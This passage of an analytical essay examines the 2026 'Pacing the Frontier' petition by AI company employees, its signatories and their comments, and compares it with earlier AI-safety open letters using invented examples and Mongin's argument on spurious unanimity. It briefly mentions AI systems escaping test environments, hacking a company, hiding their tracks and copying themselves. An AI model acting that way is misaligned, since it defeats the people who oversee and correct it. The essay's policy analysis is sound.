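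### How many signed, and out of how many

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list and the comments on 28 July, when there were 1,134 signatories. According to Mowshowitz, the count had reached 1,224 a day later. It was 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another company.

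On the first evening, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each of three companies by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The table shows his figures, which Mowshowitz reprints, beside those in akrolsmir's copy.

| Company | Signatories in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
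| Google or Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The percentages are unreliable. LinkedIn's employee counts can include contractors and people who have left, and they miss anyone without a profile. Trask counted signatories by searching the website for company names, so he may have counted some people twice. Google's percentage is the least reliable. The 10,219 employees can only be a part of Google, presumably DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. The percentage is therefore too high for Google as a whole and could be too high or too low for DeepMind.

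Even exact figures wouldn't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagreed. Some may never have seen the petition, and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than the 4% of all staff who signed across the three companies.

The senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk were not on the first day's list. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

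People could also sign anonymously, and 267 of the first 1,134 did. Anonymity protects people who fear for their careers, like the employee who wrote to Tegmark in 2025, but anonymous signatures add less to common knowledge.

### When the 70 commenters think the danger comes

The comments are the best evidence of what signatories meant, though only about 6% of signatories left one. Meta's staff were especially likely to comment, with 14 comments from 62 signatories, compared with 22 from Anthropic's 533. The website describes all the comments as personal views.

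Classifying all 70 by what they say about the present pace gives three groups:

- 17 commenters treat today's pace, race or AI systems as already a danger, or want a slowdown or binding rules without waiting for further signs.
- 25 place the danger in the future, or treat slowing down as something the world may need.
- 28 take no clear position on timing. Ali Egal of Anthropic wrote only "Think of all we love".

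Perhaps ten of these are borderline. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries about "the current pace", but he is in the second group because he writes about measures that people "may urgently want" in the near future. The counts are a rough guide to the comments, and we can't use them to infer the views of the thousand or so signatories who didn't write one.

In the first group, Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "quite scared of the pace of progress". His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell pointed out that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, was the only one of the 70 to write outright that the pace was not yet dangerous, though he expected that automated research could make it so within a couple of years.

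Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president for AI research, was just as cautious about the remedy. She called deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. But she wanted people to design it now because she thought nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. The request suits both Edwards-Appell, who wants to slow AI development today, and Song, who may never want to, because both want a way to do it.

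### What they think could go wrong

About 15 commenters mention people losing control of AI or being unable to oversee it. About seven mention deliberate attacks or other misuse, and most of them also mention loss of control. Three mention concentrated power. The most common theme, in about 20 comments, is the race between companies or countries. A race explains why people take risks but not how the harm would happen, so many commenters are no more specific about that than the statement is.

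Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared resisting it to playing chess against a much stronger opponent: "You will just lose." An anonymous colleague at Meta thought people had exaggerated the security skills of the most advanced models, but worried that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals and schools around the clock. Pacing the frontier wouldn't do much about that, and the 2023 pause wouldn't have either.

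Alex Zhao of OpenAI was most afraid of an arms race with China. He thought American labs might find it fairly easy to coordinate, but that competition between countries could push governments and companies to take excessive risks. He recalled that the Manhattan Project had tested its bomb despite a fear of igniting the atmosphere.

Two of the three people who wrote about concentrated power thought pacing itself might cause it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many slowdown proposals would put AI in the hands of a few people, and he wanted time to invent a better proposal. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems that only a select few can use. Ordinary users would then have worse AI while the frontier moved as fast as before.

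### What they want pacing to include

The widest disagreement is about what the tools should do. This table lists some of the positions in akrolsmir's copy.

| Signatory | Main worry | What pacing should include |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Misuse and misalignment | The means to enact a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development" |
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Every path without a slowdown | A negotiated slowdown in the near future |
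| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Safety gets only brief attention | The same pace of research, with more of it on safety |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | A loss of human oversight | Transparency at home first, then verifiable international coordination |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Harm to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment | Binding regulation now |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Cyberattacks; progress too fast to govern | International rules based on measured risk, with no arbitrary thresholds |
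| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | AI that is useful for both good and harm | Tools that are not "expansive or excessive" |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Competitors who don't slow down | Enforceable coordination while America keeps its lead |
| Lauren Deason, Meta | None given | International cooperation to define pacing |

Carroll mentions a ban, which would end AI research and development entirely, only as something people may come to want. Atwood, by contrast, wrote that slowing down does not mean doing less research and development. She would keep the total the same and shift effort from capabilities to safety.

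Moore wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while competitors advance. An anonymous colleague at OpenAI wanted an effort that was not tied to any one country. These positions are compatible only if other governments accept an agreement that preserves the American lead, and China's government would have an obvious reason to refuse.

Deason supported international cooperation to define pacing, but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what the ability to pace the frontier means. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and he signed so that any attempt would at least be planned.

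None of the 70 commenters rejects the request. They agree that somebody should develop the tools but disagree about what the tools are for. The Decoder concluded from such comments that signing doesn't mean agreement, which is too strong here, though it would be a fair description of the pause letter.

Robert O'Callahan of Google, who had also signed the pause letter and published his reasons, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the new statement "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement". He believed that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and suspected that people who looked for hidden commercial motives were partly afraid to accept that the signatories meant it.

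O'Callahan answered the objection about China at more length than in 2023. He generally despised the Chinese Communist Party but thought that controlling AI was as much in its interest as in anyone's. He asked people who want to "win the AI race" where the finish line was. He also argued that the West could check on China more easily than China could check on the West, because the leading Chinese companies publish their models and everyone would notice if they stopped. That check works less well if a company publishes one model and keeps a better one to itself, so an agreement would still need the verification that he called very difficult.

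### Could the drafters have written more?

Mowshowitz called the text "masterfully worded" and placed it on the Pareto frontier, meaning that the drafters couldn't have made it franker without getting a shorter or less distinguished list of signatories, or improved the list without making the text less frank. He credited them with three decisions. They separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now, they used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and they left out the full extent of the danger. People could therefore sign without believing that it was time to slow down, or that AI might kill everyone.

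Soares went through the text clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He first criticised the opening line, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed. In his view, experts actually disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that it could improve people's commutes.

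He liked the sentence about automated research and the admission that society might need to buy time. He mainly objected to the stated purpose of that time, which is to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's problems, such as models that break out of a test environment and hack a company, while signatories would mean future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves, and eventually run factories that crowd humanity off the planet. He also thought that neither security measures nor oversight could contain a superintelligence that was improving itself.

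Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He saw no reason to be timid in the rest of the sentence, since "may need" already left the signatories uncommitted.

Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right choice. He preferred Soares's sentence to the original, but believed many signatories would not have accepted the word "stop". He defended security measures and oversight as necessary, even if not sufficient. Soares dismissed the line about building on existing work to monitor new models as an attempt to look in control. Mowshowitz thought it was a sales pitch to a White House that was already doing that work.

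Neither of them had seen rival drafts, so nobody can say how many names a bolder text would have lost. But the signatories' own words support Mowshowitz's view that "stop" would have lost some. The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed, but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Moore and Song would probably also have hesitated to sign a call to stop.

The defence is weaker for some of the other soft phrases. The second paragraph begins "To realize AI's potential", and Soares objected that AI also has the potential to wipe people out. Mowshowitz himself would have preferred "potential upside", and a chief scientist would be very unlikely to refuse to sign over the extra word.

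Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed the text as written but disliked the same phrase. By his own very approximate estimate, there was a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and another 30% chance of a future that fell far short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. He thought the pressing reason to buy time was to avoid killing a lot of people, with realising AI's potential second. His list of uses for the time was far more concrete than the statement's, and included independent audits of AI companies and better defences against biological threats.

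Thomas fits Soares's theory that signatories meant something worse than readers would understand, but others don't. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team on oversight at Google, called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time, so he presumably meant the text literally. The anonymous Meta employee who worried about hospitals was thinking of ordinary cyberattacks. Soares was right that the phrase allows two meanings, but the signatories are divided between them, and a reader can't tell from the list who meant which.

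The policy researcher Tim Fist made the more practical criticism that the signatories don't specify what an intervention would look like, or offer evidence of the danger that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought that including either would have been a serious mistake.

His readers disagreed about whether lawmakers would care. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that public signals like this are extremely useful, because politicians know how little they know and need outside support to justify acting. Another thought the petition had the wrong target, since employees have power over their managers but little over a government that doesn't want international bodies to make decisions about a military technology.

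### One word, several speeds

Anthropic had used plainer language in June, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). When it endorsed the petition in July, it wrote of tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of AI development so society can prepare". It told CNN that this included "the ability to slow it".

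OpenAI's endorsement was more distant. The company believed that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Both endorsements left out the word "automated", so the companies had apparently accepted a broader target than a strict reading of the request required. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

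In the same weeks, OpenAI also signed a rival open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Willison, Microsoft organised it to discourage the government from restricting models that anyone can download and modify. The two texts don't contradict each other, and *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't mention open models. But once a company has published a powerful model, no regulator can slow down the people who have copied it.

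Journalists replaced "pace" with more familiar words. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, when they had asked for the means to do so. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more exactly described tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", and called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

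Dean Ball, who had attacked the 2025 prohibition and now worked for OpenAI, signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan. In August he said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He meant slower than the speed he expected after automation.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expected that full automation would bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which now takes three to six months, at least every 24 hours. If a regulator required a week's wait between such leaps, that would cut the speed by six-sevenths, but AI would still be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

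Ball's reading may be common among signatories, but Kaufmann wrote that things are already going too fast, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Both presumably think the right speed is below today's. The word "pace" therefore covers speeds lower and higher than the present one, as well as Carroll's possible speed of zero.

In a letter that August, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the companies pause at once. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints the letter. One of the tools the signatories wanted could reasonably be called a pause button, but they had not asked anyone to use it.

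### The legislators' version

State legislators were the next to adopt the word "pacing". On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The five signatories, from New York, Illinois and California, include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

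The employees had asked a government to act because the companies could not act alone, but the legislators thought governments were too slow and turned to the companies instead. John Schulman of Thinking Machines had suggested something similar in his comment on the July petition, hoping the labs would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

Bores and colleagues were also more definite. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it, though not as a replacement for laws. They would end the effort once progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race for capabilities. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so the companies would have to agree on one before they could tell whether they had met that condition.

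Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, because rival companies that agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. Stephanie Chan of Google had mentioned antitrust rules in her July comment, and Hammond had proposed a consortium with a narrow legal exemption. The legislators don't mention the problem.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Nine days later, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its "must" was considerably stronger than the wording of the July signatories, who had written that society "may need the option" to buy time. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

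The first of the three measures was the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, whose company had not been on the July list, posted "Dario is right" without saying which of the three measures he would accept.

Evaluators inside a company can find problems early and report honestly on how fast the work is going. An agreement to slow down would need them, but their presence alone doesn't slow the work. The two companies had therefore agreed on the word and on the one measure that didn't require them to change speed.

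Some accounts of the essay also used the word more vaguely. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* summarised "pacing the frontier" as including embedded evaluators and coordinated safety standards, and didn't mention speed. A company could follow every standard and still develop AI as fast as it liked, unless the standards limited speed.

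Zuckerberg disagreed indirectly. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On his account, a company could slow down alone when it had to, but his chief scientist had signed a statement in July saying that every company was under intense pressure not to.

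## Does the wording hide disagreement? The cases compared

The five joint texts leave out different things. The table compares them by the four kinds of claim a warning can make, and by who did and did not sign.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | *Science* paper, May 2024 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
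| Length | About 590 words | 22 words | Four pages | 30 words | 157 words |
| Risk | Yes | Yes, taken for granted | Yes | Only implied | Yes |
| Size | "Profound"; no probability | Extinction; no probability | Up to extinction; no probability | None | Loss of control; no outcome or probability |
| Mechanism | Several, as questions | None | Several, in detail | None | Automated research outruns human control |
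| Remedy | Pause of at least six months; list of policies | None | One-third of budgets for safety; liability; readiness to license or halt | Conditional prohibition | Government support for developing pacing tools |
| Signed | 27,565, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | More than 500, including Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell | 71,390, including Bengio, Hinton, Bannon and Rice | 1,324 employees of AI companies, including Amodei |
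| Stayed out | Hinton; heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta's leaders | Not open for signature | Heads of the leading American AI companies | Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg, on the first day |

The word counts leave out preambles, footnotes and names. The totals for the pause letter and the 2025 statement are the Future of Life Institute's own, and the total for 2026 comes from Willison.

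None of the texts contains a probability, not even the four-page *Science* paper. A number is probably the hardest claim for signatories to agree on. Two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and 90% can both sign a warning of "profound risks", but no single figure would suit them both.

Length explains little about the number of signatures. The pause letter has about 27 times as many words as the Statement on AI Risk and roughly 50 times as many signatures. But the Center for AI Safety wanted experts and public figures to sign the statement, while the Future of Life Institute collected names for the letter from the general public.

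How much a text would require people to give up is a better predictor of whether they sign. Altman and Amodei signed the May 2023 statement, which required nothing of them, but neither signed the two texts that would have stopped part of their companies' work. The 2026 text made a request to the government and did not yet require anyone to slow down. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* draws a similar contrast, but says that "all the major AI company leaders" supported the 2023 statement. That is an overstatement, since the Center for AI Safety itself noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

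What signatories would have to give up also helps to explain why a demand for a prohibition attracted such a varied group. The Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the same list. Neither would have to give up a product if the prohibition became law. The 2025 list was therefore broader than the 2023 one across politics and religion, and narrower at the top of the industry.

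The comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the texts differ in many other ways. The institute published the pause letter just after GPT-4 came out, and the employees published theirs a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The organisers and the people they wanted to persuade also differed. In a few cases the same person considered two texts, but other things had changed in between. Hinton, for example, left Google between the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk.

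Absence from a list of names is also weak evidence of disagreement. Altman was not among the first day's signatories of Pacing the Frontier, but he said on a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to "harden", as Gold reported.

The signatory lists also overlap. Bengio and Russell signed all of the first four texts, so treating these as four separate warnings from AI experts counts some experts more than once.

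An organiser could test how many signatures a phrase loses by randomly splitting the invitation list in two, sending each half a different version of the draft, and comparing the replies. This would take little work, but it would be awkward if the recipients found out that there were two versions.

### What extra clauses cost: an invented example

Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people to sign a text. Each clause is acceptable to 85% of them, and people sign only if they accept every clause. With one clause, 850 people sign. The number who sign a longer text depends on whether the same people object to each clause.

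If people accept or reject each clause independently, five clauses keep 0.85⁵ of the 1,000 invited people, or about 444, and ten keep about 197. If the same people accept every clause, all 850 stay however many clauses the organisers add. In the worst case, each clause loses a different 150 people, which leaves 250 signatories after five clauses and none after seven.

Real objections probably fall somewhere in between. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is nonsense will dislike most clauses of a warning, so those clauses lose many of the same signatures. Different remedies are more likely to put off different people. A call for licences puts off people who fear that a few companies will own everything, and a call for a halt puts off people who want development to continue under supervision. Drafters who want as many names as possible therefore have some reason to cut the remedies first.

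The least realistic assumption is that people sign only what they fully accept, since the MIT students found signatories of the pause letter who disagreed with most of it. If people in the example instead have independent views on each clause and will sign despite disliking up to two, about 820 of the 1,000 sign the ten-clause text, nearly as many as signed the single clause under the strict rule. Only 197 of them accept the whole text, and nobody can tell from the list which ones do.

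A signature is still fairly good evidence that the signatory supports a particular clause, because about 89% of the signatories in this example accept it. The share would be lower with signatories like Moshe Vardi, who disagreed with almost every line. A long text can therefore win as many names as a short one, but mostly because people overlook the parts they dislike, which makes each name weaker evidence of support for any given part.

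### A shared 10% risk: a second invented example

Two people, A and B, both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A puts loss of control at 9% and misuse at 1%, while B puts loss of control at 1% and misuse at 9%. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 10%. A and B can both honestly sign a sentence about a 10% risk, and that sentence would be more exact than anything in the five texts.

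Somebody then proposes a measure that would halve the risk of loss of control but double the risk of misuse. Publishing the most advanced models might conceivably do this, if it helped outside researchers find hidden faults and also helped criminals remove the safeguards.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the measure | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| A, after | 4.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
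| B, before the measure | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| B, after | 0.5% | 18% | 18.5% |

The measure removes about a third of the danger by A's estimates and nearly doubles it by B's. It helps only if loss of control is more than twice as likely as misuse. An official deciding on the measure therefore needs to know how the 10% divides between loss of control and misuse, but the statement A and B signed gives only the total.

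This wouldn't matter for other measures. If a pause halved both risks, A and B would each put the risk at 5%, and they could campaign for the pause together for years without discovering that they disagreed. So drafters can leave out the mechanism fairly safely when the likely remedies reduce all the harms that signatories have in mind, but the omission becomes serious when a remedy makes one harm less likely and another more likely.

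### Mongin's argument

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that agreement on a conclusion may carry no weight when people's reasons conflict. He was criticizing the Pareto principle, which economists use to judge policies. Under this principle, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, an impartial observer, such as a policymaker, should prefer it too.

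Mongin's main example is a bridge from a poor country to a rich and fast-changing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods, people and techniques that a way of life they consider backward will disappear, and they are delighted. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businessmen. They expect the bridge just to make life a little more convenient. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to build it as soon as they agree, so cost is not an issue. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build.

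His argument has three premises. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. The fact that people prefer an option isn't such a reason, since they may be following a taste or may have overlooked a consequence. And the observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and their grounds for holding them. When those grounds conflict, the observer has no basis within these limits for choosing whose to adopt. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer to support or oppose the bridge, and an observer who does support it has sided with one of the groups.

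Mongin also gives a formal version, which fits on one line after some rearranging. Suppose option *a* leads to outcome *c* if some event *E* happens and to outcome *c′* if it does not, while option *b* does the reverse. With *P* for a person's probabilities and *U* for how much they value an outcome, the expected advantage of *a* over *b* is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

One person thinks *E* is likely and prefers *c*, so both brackets are positive. Another thinks *E* is unlikely and prefers *c′*, so both brackets are negative. The product is positive in both cases, so both people choose *a*, though they disagree about the facts and about which outcome is better. Mongin shows that such cases are common. On standard assumptions about rational choice, they arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

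The 2025 statement could easily produce an agreement like this. One signatory might want superintelligence and expect scientists to agree one day that it is safe, while another might think building it is immoral and expect scientists never to agree. Both would support a prohibition that lasts until there is a consensus, but one of them would eventually be badly disappointed. Bengio and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore are fairly close to this pair.

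A and B in the second invented example are a milder case, because both want to avoid a catastrophe and differ only about the facts. Mongin would still call their agreement spurious, since he uses the term whenever people share a preference but not the reasons for it. But his argument relies on reasons that conflict, and many of the reasons behind the pause letter don't. One signatory's fear of mass unemployment and another's fear of extinction can both be justified, and a pause might help with both.

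Signing a statement is also more like voting than like having a preference, and Mongin distinguishes the two. Voters can unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them consider the worst of the three, usually for strategic reasons. Such an election may be legitimate, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it because the voters never shared a preference. Alessandro Perilli signed a demand for a pause that he did not want, so in his case there is no shared preference for Mongin's argument to undermine. Mongin also assumes reflective people who can state their reasons, which excludes anyone who misread the text, as Bruce Schneier did. And signatories choose themselves, so their list lacks the authority of an election.

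The Statement on AI Risk is partly a factual claim, and Mongin has a separate argument about shared beliefs. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball expects the other person's to be black and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can tell from their agreement that both drew white, so the number is even and both are wrong.

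Something similar could happen with AI company employees. Suppose people at three laboratories have each seen one confidential near-accident, and each assumes it was exceptional. They would all sign a moderate warning, but a reader who knew about all the near-accidents should be more worried than any of them. Conversely, if a thousand signatories all rely on the same few published papers, their names are hardly better evidence than ten names would be.

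In Mongin's example, the mistake disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. That is a good argument for creating common knowledge, but the answers in his example show exactly what each person saw, and it is hard to tell from a signature why somebody signed.

Sunstein's support for incompletely theorized agreements need not contradict Mongin, because Sunstein was asking a different question, namely how people who disagree can still decide things together. Two judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons can settle the case without claiming that their agreement proves them right.

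### Silence, ambiguity and postponement

Drafters can leave room for disagreement by saying nothing about a point, choosing a word that people read in two ways, or requesting something that postpones the real choice. All five groups did at least two of these.

| Text | Silence | Ambiguity | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | When the pause must end | "More powerful than GPT-4"; "pause" | Safety rules, to be written during the pause |
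| Statement on AI Risk | Probability, mechanism and remedy | "Alongside"; "priority" | None |
| *Science* paper | Probability; what counts as safety spending | None of importance | Whether to license or halt |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Who enforces the prohibition | "Superintelligence"; "prohibition" | Whether ever to build it |
| Pacing the Frontier | Probability; how bad the result could be | "Pace"; "emerging risks" | Whether and when to slow down |

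Leaving something out of a statement mostly limits what readers can conclude from it. Anyone can see that the 22-word statement gives no mechanism for extinction, and DW's reporters listed its gaps the day it came out. Readers are misled when someone else fills in the gaps. The Daily Beast's headline, *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, describes a danger that appears in the preamble of the 2025 statement but not in the sentence itself.

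Organisers do this as well. In its press release of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety claimed that the signatories were establishing the risk of extinction as "one of the world's most important problems", which is stronger than calling it a global priority. Its preamble was weaker than the statement, referring only to people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", which Schneier could have accepted without regret. DW pointed out that the preamble was also more than twice as long as the statement. So on the first day readers could find three versions of the claim, of different strengths, and the signatories had signed only one.

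Ambiguity is more misleading, because a reader who finds one clear meaning has no reason to look for another. Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war, industry leaders say*, gave readers the impression that "alongside" meant "equal to". Dan Hendrycks was more careful in the press release, where he asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

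The pause letter has several ambiguities that its critics mostly missed:

- The drafters wrote "more powerful than GPT-4", but in its FAQ the Future of Life Institute described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". A small model can be more powerful than a large one if its developers train it better.
- They wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As a precedent, the Future of Life Institute cited an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is much easier to meet, since it allows for risks that are worth taking.
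- They argued that society had "hit pause" on other technologies, and a footnote gives human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Nobody proposes to resume eugenics after six months.

The letter also says that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", a condition with no time limit. Together with the footnote, this condition makes the letter look like an early draft of the 2025 prohibition, but someone who read only the headline demand signed up for a six-month pause. The text supports both readings, so a signature doesn't show which one the signatory meant.

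Even "international" is open to interpretation in the 2026 text. Dean Ball, whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, wrote that the effort could begin with only the United States and China. Many other governments would presumably read the word differently.

Postponing a disagreement misleads least, provided the drafters admit to it. The employees openly asked only for preparation. Ball did not know "whether or when" anyone should slow AI development, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Both could sign without misreading the statement. Its wording was clear, and the reporters who took it for a call to slow down misread it.

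Postponing a choice creates a practical problem, because the choice may never come, or may fall to whoever is in power when it does. The 2025 statement has a further problem. "Prohibition" sounds like a final decision, so signatories who never want superintelligence may not notice that it isn't one.

Of these gaps, the different readings of "alongside", "pause" and "prohibition" are the most likely to mislead the public about what signatories want. Omitting probabilities loses more information, but a reader who looks for a number can see that there isn't one.

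### Is a short text worth it?

The best argument for a short text is that there are often several reasons for the same step, each sufficient on its own. Mowshowitz called the case for preparing to pace AI "rather overdetermined", meaning that many beliefs about AI lead to it. If any one of five reasons would justify the step, giving only one loses people who hold the other four and does not strengthen the case.

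It is also easier to infer what each signatory of a short text accepted. Someone who signs 22 words has probably accepted nearly all of them, though Schneier's case shows that this isn't a safe assumption, while a signatory of a 590-word text may have accepted any part of it. Short texts also stay relevant longer. AI companies passed the pause letter's GPT-4 threshold long ago, but a government could still act on the Statement on AI Risk.

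A list of names can inform even specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo had published his own guesses about how governments and companies would handle advanced AI, and according to Mowshowitz, he became substantially more optimistic after the employees' statement appeared. Kokotajlo stressed that his numbers were still guesses. He had mainly learned that so many employees would sign, which shows people's willingness to act rather than how dangerous AI is.

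However, a statement that everyone can accept reflects the views of its least worried signatories. If the signatories' estimates of the risk run from 1% to 90%, the drafters have to write something that those at 1% will sign. Readers who don't know this will take the statement for the typical signatory's view. For example, Drake Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, but the public read that he and his colleagues saw "a real risk".

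General wording also lets other people later cite signatories' agreement in support of demands those signatories may not share. The pause letter did this with the Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier list that, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, both leaders of AI labs and sceptics like Yann LeCun had agreed to. The letter quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", said this was not happening, and demanded a pause. LeCun had accepted the principle but did not sign the letter. The same can happen to anyone who signs a general warning. When Californian legislators proposed a law in 2024, some signatories took the opposite side from companies run by other signatories.

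The argument for brevity is strongest for Pacing the Frontier, because its signatories at least agree on a request that a government can grant or refuse. The 22-word Statement on AI Risk was long enough to break a taboo, but the argument is weaker if the aim was to guide policy, because "a global priority" commits nobody to anything in particular.

Organisers could avoid much of the damage without changing the wording of the statement. Pacing the Frontier published personal comments next to the names, whereas in 2023 readers had to wait for Schneier's blog post to learn what he had meant. A future organiser could also ask every signatory two optional questions, about which mechanism worries them most and which remedy they would support, and publish the totals under the statement. Some people would not answer, but the totals would show how far the rest agreed.
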